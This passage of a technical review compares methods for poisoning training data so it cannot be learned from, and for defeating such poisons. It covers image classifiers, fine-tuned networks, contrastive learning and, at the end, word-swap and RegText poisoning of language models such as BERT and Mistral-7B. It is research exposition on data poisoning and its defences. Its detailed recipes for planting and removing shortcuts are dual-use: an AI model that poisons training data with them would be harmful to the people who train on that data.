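Zhu and colleagues base their own defence on the finding from their detection tests that a two-layer network can fit most poisons but not clean photographs. They try to hide whatever such a network can detect. The trainer adversarially trains a two-layer network on the poisoned data, uses it to compute one error-maximising change for each image, and adds these changes to the images. The trainer then trains the real network on the changed images, using the strong augmentation, such as random resizing and colour changes, that stopped the two-layer test from detecting the poison. Computing the changes on the small network is more than three times as fast as on a ResNet-18.

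They compared the defences on CIFAR-10:

| Poison | No defence | Adversarial training | UEraser | Strong augmentation | Augmentation and added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 10.09% | 84.00% | 86.37% | 75.62% | 88.01% |
| Error-maximising | 7.19% | 84.75% | 47.46% | 56.96% | 61.19% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.30% | 81.06% | 78.39% | 79.21% | 79.28% |
| Neural tangent | 11.23% | 84.19% | 82.15% | 78.48% | 89.00% |
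| Autoregressive | 17.18% | 85.25% | 87.21% | 75.81% | 80.20% |
| Class-wise flat regions | 19.86% | 85.78% | 82.66% | 77.20% | 93.51% |
| EntF | 83.10% | 73.61% | 87.40% | 90.84% | 88.17% |

The defence works best when its two parts are combined. Against error-minimising noise, the added changes alone gave 10.72% test accuracy, the augmentation alone gave 75.62%, and both together gave 88.01%.

Zhu and colleagues' result on error-maximising noise is 61.19%, more than 23 points below adversarial training, though they describe it as a little below the best. UEraser does even worse on this noise. One likely reason is that an augmentation that preserves a cat's features may also preserve the frog features that the poisoner added to the image.

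Poisoners have begun to design their poisons more directly to withstand augmentation. Li and colleagues describe a method, DH, that hides the content of another picture in each image, because they expect high-level features to survive augmentation better than fine texture does. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that unlearnable examples are often fragile under common training methods and augmentations.

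### Which measure to try first

| Measure | Poisons it handles well | Training cost | Accuracy cost on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | Most poisons within 8/255 | About 11 times, with ten PGD steps | 9 points on CIFAR-10 |
| Adversarial training, 1/255 | Error-maximising | The same for the same number of steps | 1 point on CIFAR-10 |
| UEraser | Error-minimising, autoregressive, EntF | About 2 times while K = 5 | Probably small |
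| Two-layer noise with augmentation | Error-minimising, neural tangent, flat regions | One small extra network | Probably small |
| Mixup | Partly, sample-wise error-minimising | Almost none | Usually small |
| DPSGD | None in these tests | Higher than ordinary training | Often large |
| Early stopping | Random class-wise | Less than ordinary training | Some, from the shorter training |

The figure for UEraser assumes that the trainer computes gradients only for the hardest copy and that computing them takes twice as long as computing the loss. "Probably small" is an inference from the high accuracy that both augmentation methods reached on some poisoned datasets.

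A trainer with trusted images can try UEraser-Lite first, then adversarial training with a small radius, and increase the radius only if accuracy on those images stays low. Without trusted images, a trainer can't tell which defence has worked, so the worst result matters more than the best. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the lowest accuracy was 73.61% for adversarial training, 61.19% for their own defence and 47.46% for UEraser. Adversarial training is therefore the safest of the three for such a trainer, at least on small images.

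## Cleaning the data before training

Adversarial training requires extra computation for every new network. With purification, the trainer processes the images once to remove the planted changes, and any network can then train on the result in the ordinary way. Because the trainer doesn't know what the original images looked like, every purification method has to assume something about how the poison differs from ordinary image content.

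### Greyscale conversion and JPEG compression

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested 12 poisoning methods and found all of them vulnerable to simple compression, such as converting the images to greyscale or saving them as JPEGs. Neither step needs clean images or a trained model. The paper argued against the belief that these poisons had no practical countermeasure.

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with one brightness value, usually

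0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.

Greyscale conversion replaces each pixel's colours with a weighted sum of red, green and blue, so a planted change survives only if it alters that sum. Raising red by 8 and lowering green by 4 alters it by about 0.04, which rounding removes, but raising all three colours by 8 alters it by the full 8. Greyscale therefore removes patterns made of colour differences and keeps patterns of light and dark.

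JPEG compression works differently:

1. Convert the colours into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values.
2. Express each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, which range from completely flat to a fine checkerboard.
3. Divide the strength of each wave by a step size and round to the nearest whole number. Finer waves generally have larger steps.

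JPEG removes fine patterns much better than coarse ones. At a quality setting of 10 out of 100, the usual brightness settings round the flat wave to a multiple of 80 and the finest wave to a multiple of 495. A poison that raises every pixel in a block by 8 adds 64 to the flat wave, which is most of a step, so it often changes the stored number. A checkerboard alternating between +8 and −8 adds about 53 to the finest wave, roughly a ninth of a step. Photographs usually contain little of that wave, so the stored number is zero with or without the poison.

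Liu and colleagues trace these differences to how much the surrogate was trained. Noise from a barely trained surrogate, such as error-minimising noise, tends to be coarse and is easier to remove with greyscale conversion. Noise from a fully trained surrogate, such as error-maximising noise, tends to be finer and is easier to remove with JPEG compression.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, compared both methods with their own purifier, AVATAR, which uses an image-generating network. These are clean test accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

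| Poison | No cleaning | Greyscale | JPEG | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.50% | 92.89% | 84.99% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimising | 24.85% | 92.09% | 84.65% | 90.95% |
| DeepConfuse | 15.75% | 83.30% | 82.87% | 89.43% |
| Robust error-minimising | 20.50% | 75.84% | 83.66% | 88.49% |
| Neural tangent | 11.49% | 63.21% | 79.26% | 87.95% |
| Linearly separable patches | 10.82% | 57.13% | 69.03% | 85.69% |
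| Autoregressive | 12.09% | 35.88% | 85.03% | 91.57% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 7.86% | 9.57% | 83.44% | 90.71% |

Converting images to greyscale almost completely undoes error-minimising noise and lowers accuracy on clean data by less than two points, but it is useless against error-maximising noise. This fits the evidence that error-maximising noise contains real features of another class, since a frog in greyscale still has a frog's shape and texture.

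JPEG is more consistent. For five of the seven poisons, accuracy is within about two points of what it is with JPEG-compressed clean data, so most of the remaining loss comes from the compression. Compression lowers accuracy by nine and a half points, about as much as adversarial training does on CIFAR-10. The patches survive compression best, probably because they consist of nearly flat 8 × 8 squares, and JPEG preserves flat areas best.

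Other simple filters did much worse. Accuracy stayed below 25% for all seven poisons after Gaussian blurring, and reducing the number of colour levels helped no more than blurring. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, raised accuracy to 57.16% on error-maximising noise but left it below 30% on the other poisons.

If a trainer has no trusted images, JPEG compression is safer than converting to greyscale, because greyscale's worst test accuracy is below chance. JPEG does lower accuracy more when the data is clean.

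### Orthogonal projection

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues remove whatever a linear classifier finds most useful for predicting the labels. If the poison is a fixed pattern for each class, the classifier's weights come to resemble those patterns, and the trainer can subtract them from every image. The procedure for K classes is:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the poisoned images, which gives a weight matrix W with one column per class.
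2. Use QR decomposition to find K perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as the columns of W. These form the matrix Q.
3. Replace the images X with X_r = (I − QQᵀ)X, where I is the identity matrix, and train the real network on the result.

Suppose an image has only two values, and the poisoner adds (3, 4) to every image of one class and subtracts it from every image of the other. If the classifier finds this direction exactly, Q is (0.6, 0.8), and

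I − QQᵀ = [ 0.64, −0.48 ; −0.48, 0.36 ].

Suppose poisoning changes an image from (2, 1) to (5, 5). Projection maps both the original and the poisoned image to (0.8, −0.6), so it removes the poison completely. It also removes everything the original image contained in the poison's direction, reducing the image's length from about 2.24 to 1. If the classifier's direction were 10 degrees off, about 17% of the poison would remain. That could still matter, because halving the strength of autoregressive noise, for example, hardly reduced its effect.

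On CIFAR-10, projection removes only 10 of 3,072 dimensions, but accuracy on clean data still falls by about four points. On clean images, the classifier's weights resemble the objects in each class, so projection discards some of the most informative parts of the picture. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared it with adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, using a ResNet-18:

| Poison | No defence | Adversarial training | Projection |
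|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Random, class-wise | 10.03% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Linearly separable patches | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| Class-wise flat regions | 10.32% | 85.74% | 86.87% |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 84.85% | 82.21% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
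| One-pixel with error-minimising | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.86% | 87.07% | 25.83% |
| Error-maximising | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |

After projection, test accuracy is above 80% for six of the eleven poisons (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say seven, which doesn't match their figures). Projection's clearest advantage over adversarial training is on the one-pixel shortcut, because the change to the pixel exceeds the radius that adversarial training covers, but a linear classifier finds it easily.

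Projection fails on error-maximising and robust error-minimising noise, even though a linear model trained on the noise alone can separate almost all of it. The trainer has to fit the classifier to the noise and the photographs together, which is harder. Autoregressive noise isn't linearly separable at all, and *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) cites this weakness as its reason for trying nonlinear transformations instead.

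The method needs no clean data and very little computation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted the linear classifier for only 20 passes over the data and found that fitting it for longer often made the result worse, possibly because it overfitted. Overfitting could be a bigger problem with large photographs, because a linear classifier can fit their labels without finding the planted pattern.

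### Limiting what an autoencoder can pass on

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. D-VAE, a purifier from 2024, uses a variational autoencoder, whose code is partly random, and limits how much information the code may carry. The basic objective is

minimise ‖x̃ − x̂‖² + λ · KL(q(z | x̃) ‖ p(z)),

where x̃ is the poisoned image, x̂ is the rebuilt one and z is the code. The KL term compares the distribution of codes for this image with a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the image. When the two are the same, the code carries no information about the image. A larger λ makes information more expensive.

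The network lowers the error most by using its limited information to represent large variations. This can remove a poison, as a simplified example shows. Suppose images vary in two independent, normally distributed ways: background brightness, with a variance of 1, and the planted pattern, with a variance of 0.01. Representing a component of variance σ² with an average squared error of D takes at least ½ ln(σ²/D) units of information, or none if D is larger than σ². At D = 0.05, brightness takes about 1.5 units and the pattern takes none, so the best code omits the pattern. At D = 0.005, the best code uses about 0.35 units for the pattern, which begins to reappear.

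A tight limit also removes fur and other fine textures, which may vary as little as the pattern does. D-VAE therefore estimates the planted pattern separately. A second decoder uses a learnable vector for each class to rebuild the pattern that the main decoder left out. The trainer subtracts this estimate from the images, then repeats the process on the partly cleaned images to get a more faithful result.

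The generative purifier AVATAR needs a model of clean images. D-VAE, another generative purifier, can learn from the poisoned images themselves, because it is trained to reconstruct the image it receives and needs only the labels to separate out the poisoning pattern. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, say that both require substantial auxiliary data, which describes AVATAR better than D-VAE.

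The discarded information can also help detect poisoning. The trainer subtracts each rebuilt image from its input, trains a small classifier to predict the label from the differences, and tests it on held-out differences. A score near 100% suggests a planted pattern. Clean photographs also leave outlines and textures in the differences, so the trainer should compare the score with one from trusted images. The differences must come from the main decoder, because the separate estimate of the pattern already uses the label and could reveal the class even in clean data.

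### Adding noise and removing it again

Dolatabadi and colleagues' AVATAR uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. The trainer starts the process partway through:

1. Choose a number of steps t and add the corresponding amount of noise to the poisoned image at once: x_t = √α_t · x̃ + √(1 − α_t) · ε. Here ε is random Gaussian noise, and α_t falls from about 1 towards 0 as t grows.
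2. Run the diffusion model's last t denoising steps on the noisy image.
3. Give the result the original label, and train on it.

With a common linear schedule of 1,000 steps, α is about 0.90 at t = 100. A planted change of 8 shrinks to about 7.6, while the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the same scale. The noise alone doesn't hide a pattern of +8 and −8 that all of a class's images share. Comparing a whole noisy image with that pattern still detects it at about ten standard deviations, because the random contributions mostly cancel.

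Most of the cleaning happens during denoising. The diffusion model rebuilds a likely natural image, which suppresses variation that is rare in natural images. Coarse variation is common in natural images, which may be why AVATAR's lowest score in the CIFAR-10 comparison was for the linearly separable patches.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tried t = 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 on CIFAR-10. Too few steps left the poison in place, and too many destroyed the subject of the picture. At t = 400 in the schedule above, the noise has a standard deviation of about 114, so the model has to generate much of the image itself.

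AVATAR has the highest accuracy of the three purifiers in the comparison on every poison except error-minimising noise, where greyscale is about a percentage point better. Its 88.49% on robust error-minimising noise is far above what Fu and colleagues got with adversarial training at a radius of 4/255.

The results on harder datasets are less even. On CIFAR-100, accuracy after purification was between 58.52% and 65.73% for the six poisons tested, compared with 75.01% for clean training. On 100 ImageNet classes, a network trained on clean data scored 80.05%, and the others scored as follows:

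| Poison, 100 ImageNet classes | No cleaning | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 9.14% | 76.52% |
| Error-minimising | 1.78% | 72.84% |
| Neural tangent | 74.74% | 71.08% |
| Linearly separable patches | 43.48% | 59.85% |
| Robust error-minimising | 13.28% | 39.79% |

The neural tangent poison did little damage here, so purification did more harm than good. Against robust error-minimising noise, AVATAR performed only about as well as adversarial training had in Fu and colleagues' test, so its advantage over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 doesn't hold here.

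Dolatabadi and colleagues also argue from a theorem that protecting images with imperceptible changes is impossible. The theorem states that if

2 ln((2‖δ‖² + 4d)/(μΔ)) ≤ tβ_t ≤ μΔ/(4d),

then the expected squared distance between the purified image and the original is at most 2(μ + 1)Δ. Here β_t is the noise variance added at step t, d is the number of values in the image, Δ is an average squared distance between images and μ is any positive constant. Both inequalities can hold only if μΔ is at least about 2.8d, which makes the limit larger than 5.6d. With pixel values between −1 and 1, no two images can be further apart than 4d. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't show that purification recovers anything, and the case for AVATAR depends on the experiments.

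### Where the purifier gets its clean data

The CIFAR-10 results use a diffusion model that had already learned from clean CIFAR-10 images. A trainer with those images wouldn't need the poisoned ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried to address this by using different images for the diffusion model and the poisoned set, and found that the overlap had made no difference. This rules out memorisation of the originals as the explanation, but the trainer still needs a large number of clean CIFAR-10 images.

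Their tests with diffusion models trained on other data are more relevant. A model trained on CIFAR-100 cleaned CIFAR-10 less well than one trained on CIFAR-10, but they report that it still did better than greyscale conversion or JPEG compression. A ready-made model trained on small ImageNet images did about as well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as models trained on each of those datasets. They also trained a model on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with error-maximising noise and used it to clean images poisoned with DeepConfuse. This raised accuracy from 15.75% to 61.70%, well below the 89.43% achieved with a diffusion model trained on clean images.

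A trainer working with everyday photographs may be able to use a public diffusion model without collecting any clean images. A suitable model would probably be harder to get for X-rays or factory sensor images.

*BridgePure* (2024) assumes a smaller amount of clean data, but each clean image must be paired with its poisoned version. If the owner protects pictures with a public tool, the trainer can get such pairs by submitting some clean pictures of their own and keeping the protected copies. The trainer can then use the pairs to learn how to reverse the change.

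If the tool adds class-wise noise, one pair per class is almost enough. Subtracting the clean image from the protected one gives that class's noise, apart from any pixels clipped at black or white, and the trainer can subtract it from the other images in the class. Sample-wise noise requires a model that has learned the general relation. *BridgePure* trains a diffusion bridge, which connects two particular images instead of connecting an image to pure noise. In a simple version, the intermediate images are

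x_s = (1 − s)x + s·x̃ + σ√(s(1 − s)) · ε,

where x is the clean image, x̃ the protected one and σ the noise strength. At s = 1 this is the protected image and at s = 0 it is the clean one. The model learns to move from 1 to 0, and the trainer then applies it to protected images whose originals are unknown.

The pairs must come from the same kind of poison as the data the trainer wants to clean. A saboteur who computes the noise privately and releases only the poisoned files leaks no pairs. The results in *BridgePure* are the best of a limited number of trials, and a trainer would need clean test images to pick the best trial in the same way.

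### Choosing a method

| Method | What the trainer needs | Extra work | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Lowest accuracy on a poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Only the poisoned images | Almost none | 92.89% | 9.57%, error-maximising |
| JPEG | Only the poisoned images | Almost none | 84.99% | 69.03%, patches |
| Orthogonal projection | The poisoned images and labels | One linear classifier | 90.16% | 13.03%, autoregressive |
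| D-VAE | The poisoned images and labels | Training autoencoders | – | – |
| AVATAR | A diffusion model of similar images | Many network passes per image | 90.16% | 85.69%, patches |
| BridgePure | Clean and poisoned pairs | Training a diffusion bridge | – | – |

The accuracies for projection come from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and the others come from Dolatabadi and colleagues. A dash means neither group tested the method. Wang and colleagues class projection among the training-time defences, which they describe as requiring massive computation, but it adds only a linear classifier and a single pass over the data to ordinary training. AVATAR is much slower. With the 200 steps used in the small-ImageNet test, cleaning 50,000 images takes 10 million passes through the diffusion model, though the trainer can reuse the cleaned images for any number of networks.

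A trainer with some trusted images can try greyscale, JPEG and projection in an afternoon and keep whichever gives the best accuracy on those images. Without trusted images, AVATAR is the best choice if a suitable diffusion model exists, and JPEG is the best of the quick methods. All the poisons in these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, and some poisoners have since designed noise to survive purification. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that most protections for images have been tested only against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

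Cleaning can also introduce a shortcut. If a trainer compresses only the images from a suspect supplier, and that supplier provided all the ship photographs, the JPEG artifacts will distinguish ships as reliably as a planted pattern would. Blurring each class differently creates a shortcut in the same way. The trainer should therefore apply the same cleaning to every class, even when only one looks poisoned.

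## Training from a pre-trained model, on images and on text

Nearly all the networks described so far started from random weights and learned from labels. Many trainers instead fine-tune a network already trained on a large dataset, which means they replace its last layer and continue training on their own data. Others train most of the network without labels. Both methods weaken most of the older poisons.

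### Fine-tuning on poisoned images

Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, leaving all its layers free to change. These are clean test accuracies, and BAIT is their own poison:

| Poison | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | SVHN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% | 55.73% | 90.96% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% | 55.53% | 37.55% |
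| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% | 55.22% | 76.45% |
| Transferable (TUE) | 10.67% | 82.72% | 55.20% | 41.15% |
| Linearly separable patches | 13.54% | 54.20% | 36.98% | 38.91% |
| Game-theoretic (GUE) | 13.25% | 23.17% | 54.09% | 39.68% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

On CIFAR-100, three of the older poisons lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy by less than a percentage point. They lowered it much more on SVHN, perhaps because a network learns little about house numbers from ImageNet photographs. The from-scratch figures for error-minimising noise and patches match those in the papers that introduced them, so they may come from a different set-up.

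After fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10, the pre-trained network scored about ten points less than a ResNet-18 usually does when trained from scratch. With error-minimising noise, it also scored below the 67.57% it reached on a clean tenth of the images in the mixing tests described earlier.

### Freezing the early layers

A trainer can also freeze some of the pre-trained layers so that fine-tuning can't change them. Wang, Ni and colleagues tried this with the four blocks of layers in a ResNet-18, again on CIFAR-10. The table shows four of the five poisons they tested.

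| Poison | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Error-minimising | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| Neural tangent | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| Robust error-minimising | 45.76% | 24.83% |
| Autoregressive | 79.27% | 12.41% |

Freezing the early blocks helped against every poison. When those blocks were trained too, autoregressive noise did as much harm as it does to a network trained from scratch, so pre-trained weights alone do not protect a network.

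That is hard to reconcile with the first table, where robust error-minimising noise left 74.46% accuracy with every layer trainable. The low learning rate that Li, Xu and colleagues used, 0.001, may explain the difference, because it would keep the early layers close to their starting point. The results from Wang, Ni and colleagues don't resolve the discrepancy, because their column for a network with no frozen layers repeats their from-scratch results. The two groups agree on which layers matter. When Li, Xu and colleagues froze one block at a time, freezing the first or second raised accuracy on several poisons, while freezing the third or fourth lowered it.

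### Why pre-trained layers resist the poison

The two groups explain this differently. Li, Xu and colleagues think that pre-training makes it easier for the network to predict a label from the real content of a picture, so it relies less on the shortcut. To support this, they replaced the pre-trained layers with random ones step by step, and accuracy on poisoned data fell each time. Wang, Ni and colleagues think that the early layers filter out the noise before it reaches the trainable layers.

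In the linear example used earlier to explain shortcuts, the planted feature was ten times as large as the true one, and clean accuracy was about 52% when the training loss reached 0.01. If pre-training makes the true feature five times larger, clean accuracy at the same loss is about 84%. Making the planted feature five times smaller has the same effect, because only the ratio between the two features matters. With both changes, clean accuracy is nearly 100%.

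To test the filtering idea, Wang, Ni and colleagues compared the features of each clean image with those of its poisoned version. With the early layers frozen, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.98 in the first two blocks, but in a network trained from scratch it fell steadily with depth. Their explanation is that early layers trained on photographs respond mainly to coarse variation, which holds most of a photograph's energy, while the noise has relatively more of its energy in fine variation.

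The filter still lets some of the poison through, though. Two feature vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.98 differ by a fifth of that length, and a network could learn a lot from a consistent difference of that size. This may be why the poisons in the table still lower accuracy by 11 to 45 points. The frequency explanation fits autoregressive noise, which is very fine and lost most of its effect. It fits error-minimising noise less well, because compression tests suggest that this noise is fairly coarse, yet it also lost much of its effect.

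Better evidence comes from changing the filter. Wang, Ni and colleagues attached small classifiers to the early layers during pre-training and added their losses to the main one:

L = L_task + λ Σₖ L_k,

where L_k is the loss of the classifier at early stage k. A larger λ forces the early layers to represent whatever helps to identify the subject. As λ rose from 1 to 7, accuracy after fine-tuning on error-minimising noise rose from 66.47% to 80.57%, and all five other poisons in the test weakened as well. A trainer could use this as a defence, but would need a clean labelled dataset for the pre-training.

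### BAIT

Computing the noise on a pre-trained surrogate isn't enough to counter training from a pre-trained model. When Li, Xu and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell from 61.82% to 59.84% with error-minimising noise and from 74.46% to 56.08% with the robust version. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that such noise could hold accuracy to 28% if the trainer started from the same weights as the surrogate, but accuracy was 45% or more with other weights.

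BAIT, published at ICLR 2026, instead looks for noise strong enough to overrule the picture. Let xᵢ be an image of class i and δᵢ the noise for that class. The poisoner wants to

minimise over δ the average of L(f(xᵢ + δⱼ; θ(δ)), j), for i ≠ j,

where θ(δ) are the weights that minimise the average of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), i). The second expression is ordinary training on the published data. The first takes a cat photograph, adds the noise belonging to frogs, and rewards the noise if the network answers "frog". Each cycle has three steps:

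1. Copy the pre-trained surrogate and train the copy for one step on images with their own class's noise and correct labels.
2. Add another class's noise to each image, and adjust that noise until the copy is more likely to predict the other class.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one step with the updated noise.

The poisoner starts with the wrong class to which the network assigns the highest probability, then uses random wrong classes, and finishes with the least probable one. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 scored 23.68% on CIFAR-10 with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two, and 14.40% with all three. The perturbation budget is the usual 8/255.

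The noise transfers fairly well to other pre-trained networks and datasets. Noise computed with ImageNet weights limited a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 to 20.58% test accuracy. When noise computed on CIFAR-10 was added to images from 100 ImageNet classes, a network pre-trained on 100 different classes reached 24.22%, compared with 37.72% to 59.44% for the older poisons.

JPEG compression is BAIT's clearest weakness. Accuracy was only 27.48% at a quality setting of 20, but it rose to 68.08% at 10, compared with 73.95% for clean images at the same setting. Li, Xu and colleagues discount this result because such compression leaves visible artefacts, but a trainer who wants a working classifier has little reason to care how the training images look. BAIT also gives all the images of a class the same noise, the kind that orthogonal projection removes best, but Li, Xu and colleagues did not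 test it against projection or adversarial training.

### Channel-level semantic perturbations

Wang, Ni and colleagues (May 2026) designed their poison, SSC, to stay effective after passing through frozen early layers. They keep the surrogate's early layers behaving like those of a pre-trained reference network, so the noise has to work on a network with such layers.

The comparison uses Gram matrices. An early layer produces many channels, each a map of where some pattern occurs in the image. If each row of a matrix F holds one channel's values, the Gram matrix FFᵀ records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places. While training the surrogate, the poisoner minimises

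L(f(x + δ; θ), y) + λ ‖Gram(x + δ) − Gram_ref(x)‖²,

where the first Gram matrix comes from the surrogate's early layers and the second from the frozen reference network on the clean image. The poisoner then updates the noise to lower the classification loss alone, resets the surrogate, and repeats. The Gram term therefore constrains the noise only indirectly, through the surrogate.

With an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-18 and frozen early layers, the results were:

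| Dataset | SSC | Best of seven older poisons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.96% | 46.88% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.39% | 40.66% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet | 31.56% | 49.35% | 0.5% |

SSC clearly lowers test accuracy more than the older methods do here, but leaves it far from chance. SSC was also weaker when the pre-training used the extra early classifiers, with test accuracy rising to 55.29% at λ = 7. Neither group tested the other's poison. BAIT's lower figures come from networks with every layer trainable, so they don't show that it would beat SSC against frozen networks.

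### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It makes two heavily altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. The trainer then freezes the network and uses the labels only to fit a linear layer on top.

In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) tested SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on CIFAR-10 with each of 16 poisons. Accuracy was 89.0% with error-minimising noise, against 91.3% on clean data, even though they also fitted the last layer on poisoned images. With nine other poisons, including autoregressive noise and the one-pixel shortcut, accuracy was between 86.1% and 90.6%. Error-maximising noise reduced accuracy much further, to 48.4% in its class-targeted form and 41.5% in its untargeted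 form.

A pattern that predicts the label is less useful to a network that never receives labels. Greyscale conversion, one of the alterations made to the images, also removes most error-minimising noise. Error-maximising noise contains real features, which survive greyscale conversion and probably mislead a network however it learns.

Wang, Zhu and Gao explain the differences with two measures of the features:

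alignment = average of ‖g(π(x)) − g(τ(x))‖²

uniformity = ln of the average of e^(−2‖g(π(x)) − g(τ(z))‖²)

Here g gives the features, scaled to length 1, x and z are separately drawn images, and π and τ are random alterations. The gap for each measure is its value on clean data minus its value on poisoned data. Across the 16 poisons, the correlation between this gap and accuracy was −0.82 for alignment and −0.88 for uniformity. But ten of the poisons hardly work and six do, and the correlations mostly reflect that split. Among the six that work, the one with the smallest uniformity gap had the second-lowest accuracy.

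Poisoners responded by applying the error-minimising idea to the contrastive loss. He, Zha and Katabi's contrastive poisoning does this without labels, but most versions of it left ordinary supervised training almost unharmed. In 2023, Ren and colleagues added a term that makes the noise separable by class (TUE), and Liu, Backes and Zhang combined contrastive noise with error-maximising noise (TP). Wang, Zhu and Gao's approach needed less computation. They computed ordinary error-minimising noise (AUE) and error-maximising noise (AAP) while applying contrastive learning's strong alterations to the images.

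The table gives accuracy after supervised training, then the highest accuracy from four contrastive methods.

| Poison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% / 92.3% | 77.4% / 67.9% | – |
| Contrastive poisoning (SimCLR) | 94.5% / 79.5% | 74.7% / 30.7% | 48 hours |
| TUE (MoCo) | 10.1% / 60.1% | 1.0% / 22.3% | 8.5 hours |
| TP | 14.8% / 61.8% | 7.5% / 27.0% | 16 hours |
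| AUE | 18.9% / 58.2% | 6.9% / 19.2% | 2.7 hours |
| AAP, class-targeted | 9.2% / 43.3% | 7.3% / 21.3% | 2.2 hours |

Greyscale produced most of AUE's effect against SimCLR. Accuracy was 83.5% with none of the strong alterations, 58.7% with greyscale alone and 52.4% with all of them. The best result came on 100 ImageNet classes, where AUE held every method to 7.5% or less. On CIFAR-10, however, a trainer who tried several contrastive methods could still train a mediocre classifier on data carrying any poison in the table. This takes considerable computation, since contrastive training typically makes about 1,000 passes over the data in large batches.

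Training on several tasks at once, as Ye and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments, can also make the label shortcut less useful.

### Changing words instead of pixels

An image poisoner can change a pixel's value by a small amount, such as 8/255, but text consists of separate words, so a text poisoner has to swap or insert whole ones. A single swap can spoil a sentence. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) gives the example of "I love you" becoming "I the you".

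They adapted error-minimising noise by changing one word per text. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. The score for putting word s in place of word w is

e_s · ∇L,

where e_s is the embedding of s and ∇L is the gradient at w's position. The poisoner picks the swap with the lowest score. If the gradient at "film" is (2, −1), a candidate with embedding (0.1, 0.4) scores −0.2 and one with (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.8, so the first should lower the loss more. The full estimate would also subtract the score of the original word. That term is the same for every candidate at one position but differs between positions, which makes the choice of position rougher than the choice of word.

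Li, Liu and Gao computed the word swaps with small networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. They tested the swaps on film-review sentiment (SST2), news topics (AG-News) and questions about a passage (SQuAD). To save time, they used only 3,200 news articles and 1,000 question-answer pairs. They required the new word to resemble the old one for the film reviews, but not for the other two datasets.

The first set of swaps, computed on an untrained network, worked on all three tasks. It worked better than the final set on the two classification tasks, so the alternating optimisation may be unnecessary. The swaps worked because they followed simple patterns. In each news category, five words accounted for at least 91% of the first set's substitutions, and no substitute word appeared in more than one category. In the question-answering data, every change fell within one word of the answer.

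They therefore dropped the optimisation and planted the patterns by hand, as hints that mark the class or the position of the answer. They report that these hints also work when a trainer fine-tunes BERT or RoBERTa, pre-trained language models with 110 and 125 million weights, and when only some users add them. Pre-training therefore seems to protect less against a planted word than against faint noise, perhaps because it doesn't teach a language model to ignore ordinary words. But a trainer can look for such hints by counting which words occur almost only in one class.

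### Large language models

RegText, from *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024), plants shortcuts in text without gradients. In the main test of sentiment and toxicity, the trainer fine-tunes a language model on ten tasks from the Natural Instructions collection, such as judging film reviews and abusive comments, and tests it on 18 others, such as judging app reviews and hate speech.

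In their 2026 review, Zhang, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, for ten passes over this training data with RegText applied. They report accuracy on three tasks, and compare it with a model retrained without the examples of those tasks:

| Task | Clean text | RegText | Retrained without the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.20% | 78.80% | 69.30% |
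| 2 | 99.20% | 87.60% | 88.00% |
| 3 | 93.89% | 76.08% | 66.07% |

RegText lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points. Chance would be 50% for a task with two equally common labels, so the model stayed well above chance. The poison looks even weaker in the last column, because on two of the tasks the model did about ten points better with the poisoned examples than without them. It evidently learned something useful from them. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried to make the model forget the three tasks, all three forgetting methods raised accuracy on tasks 2 and 3 instead.

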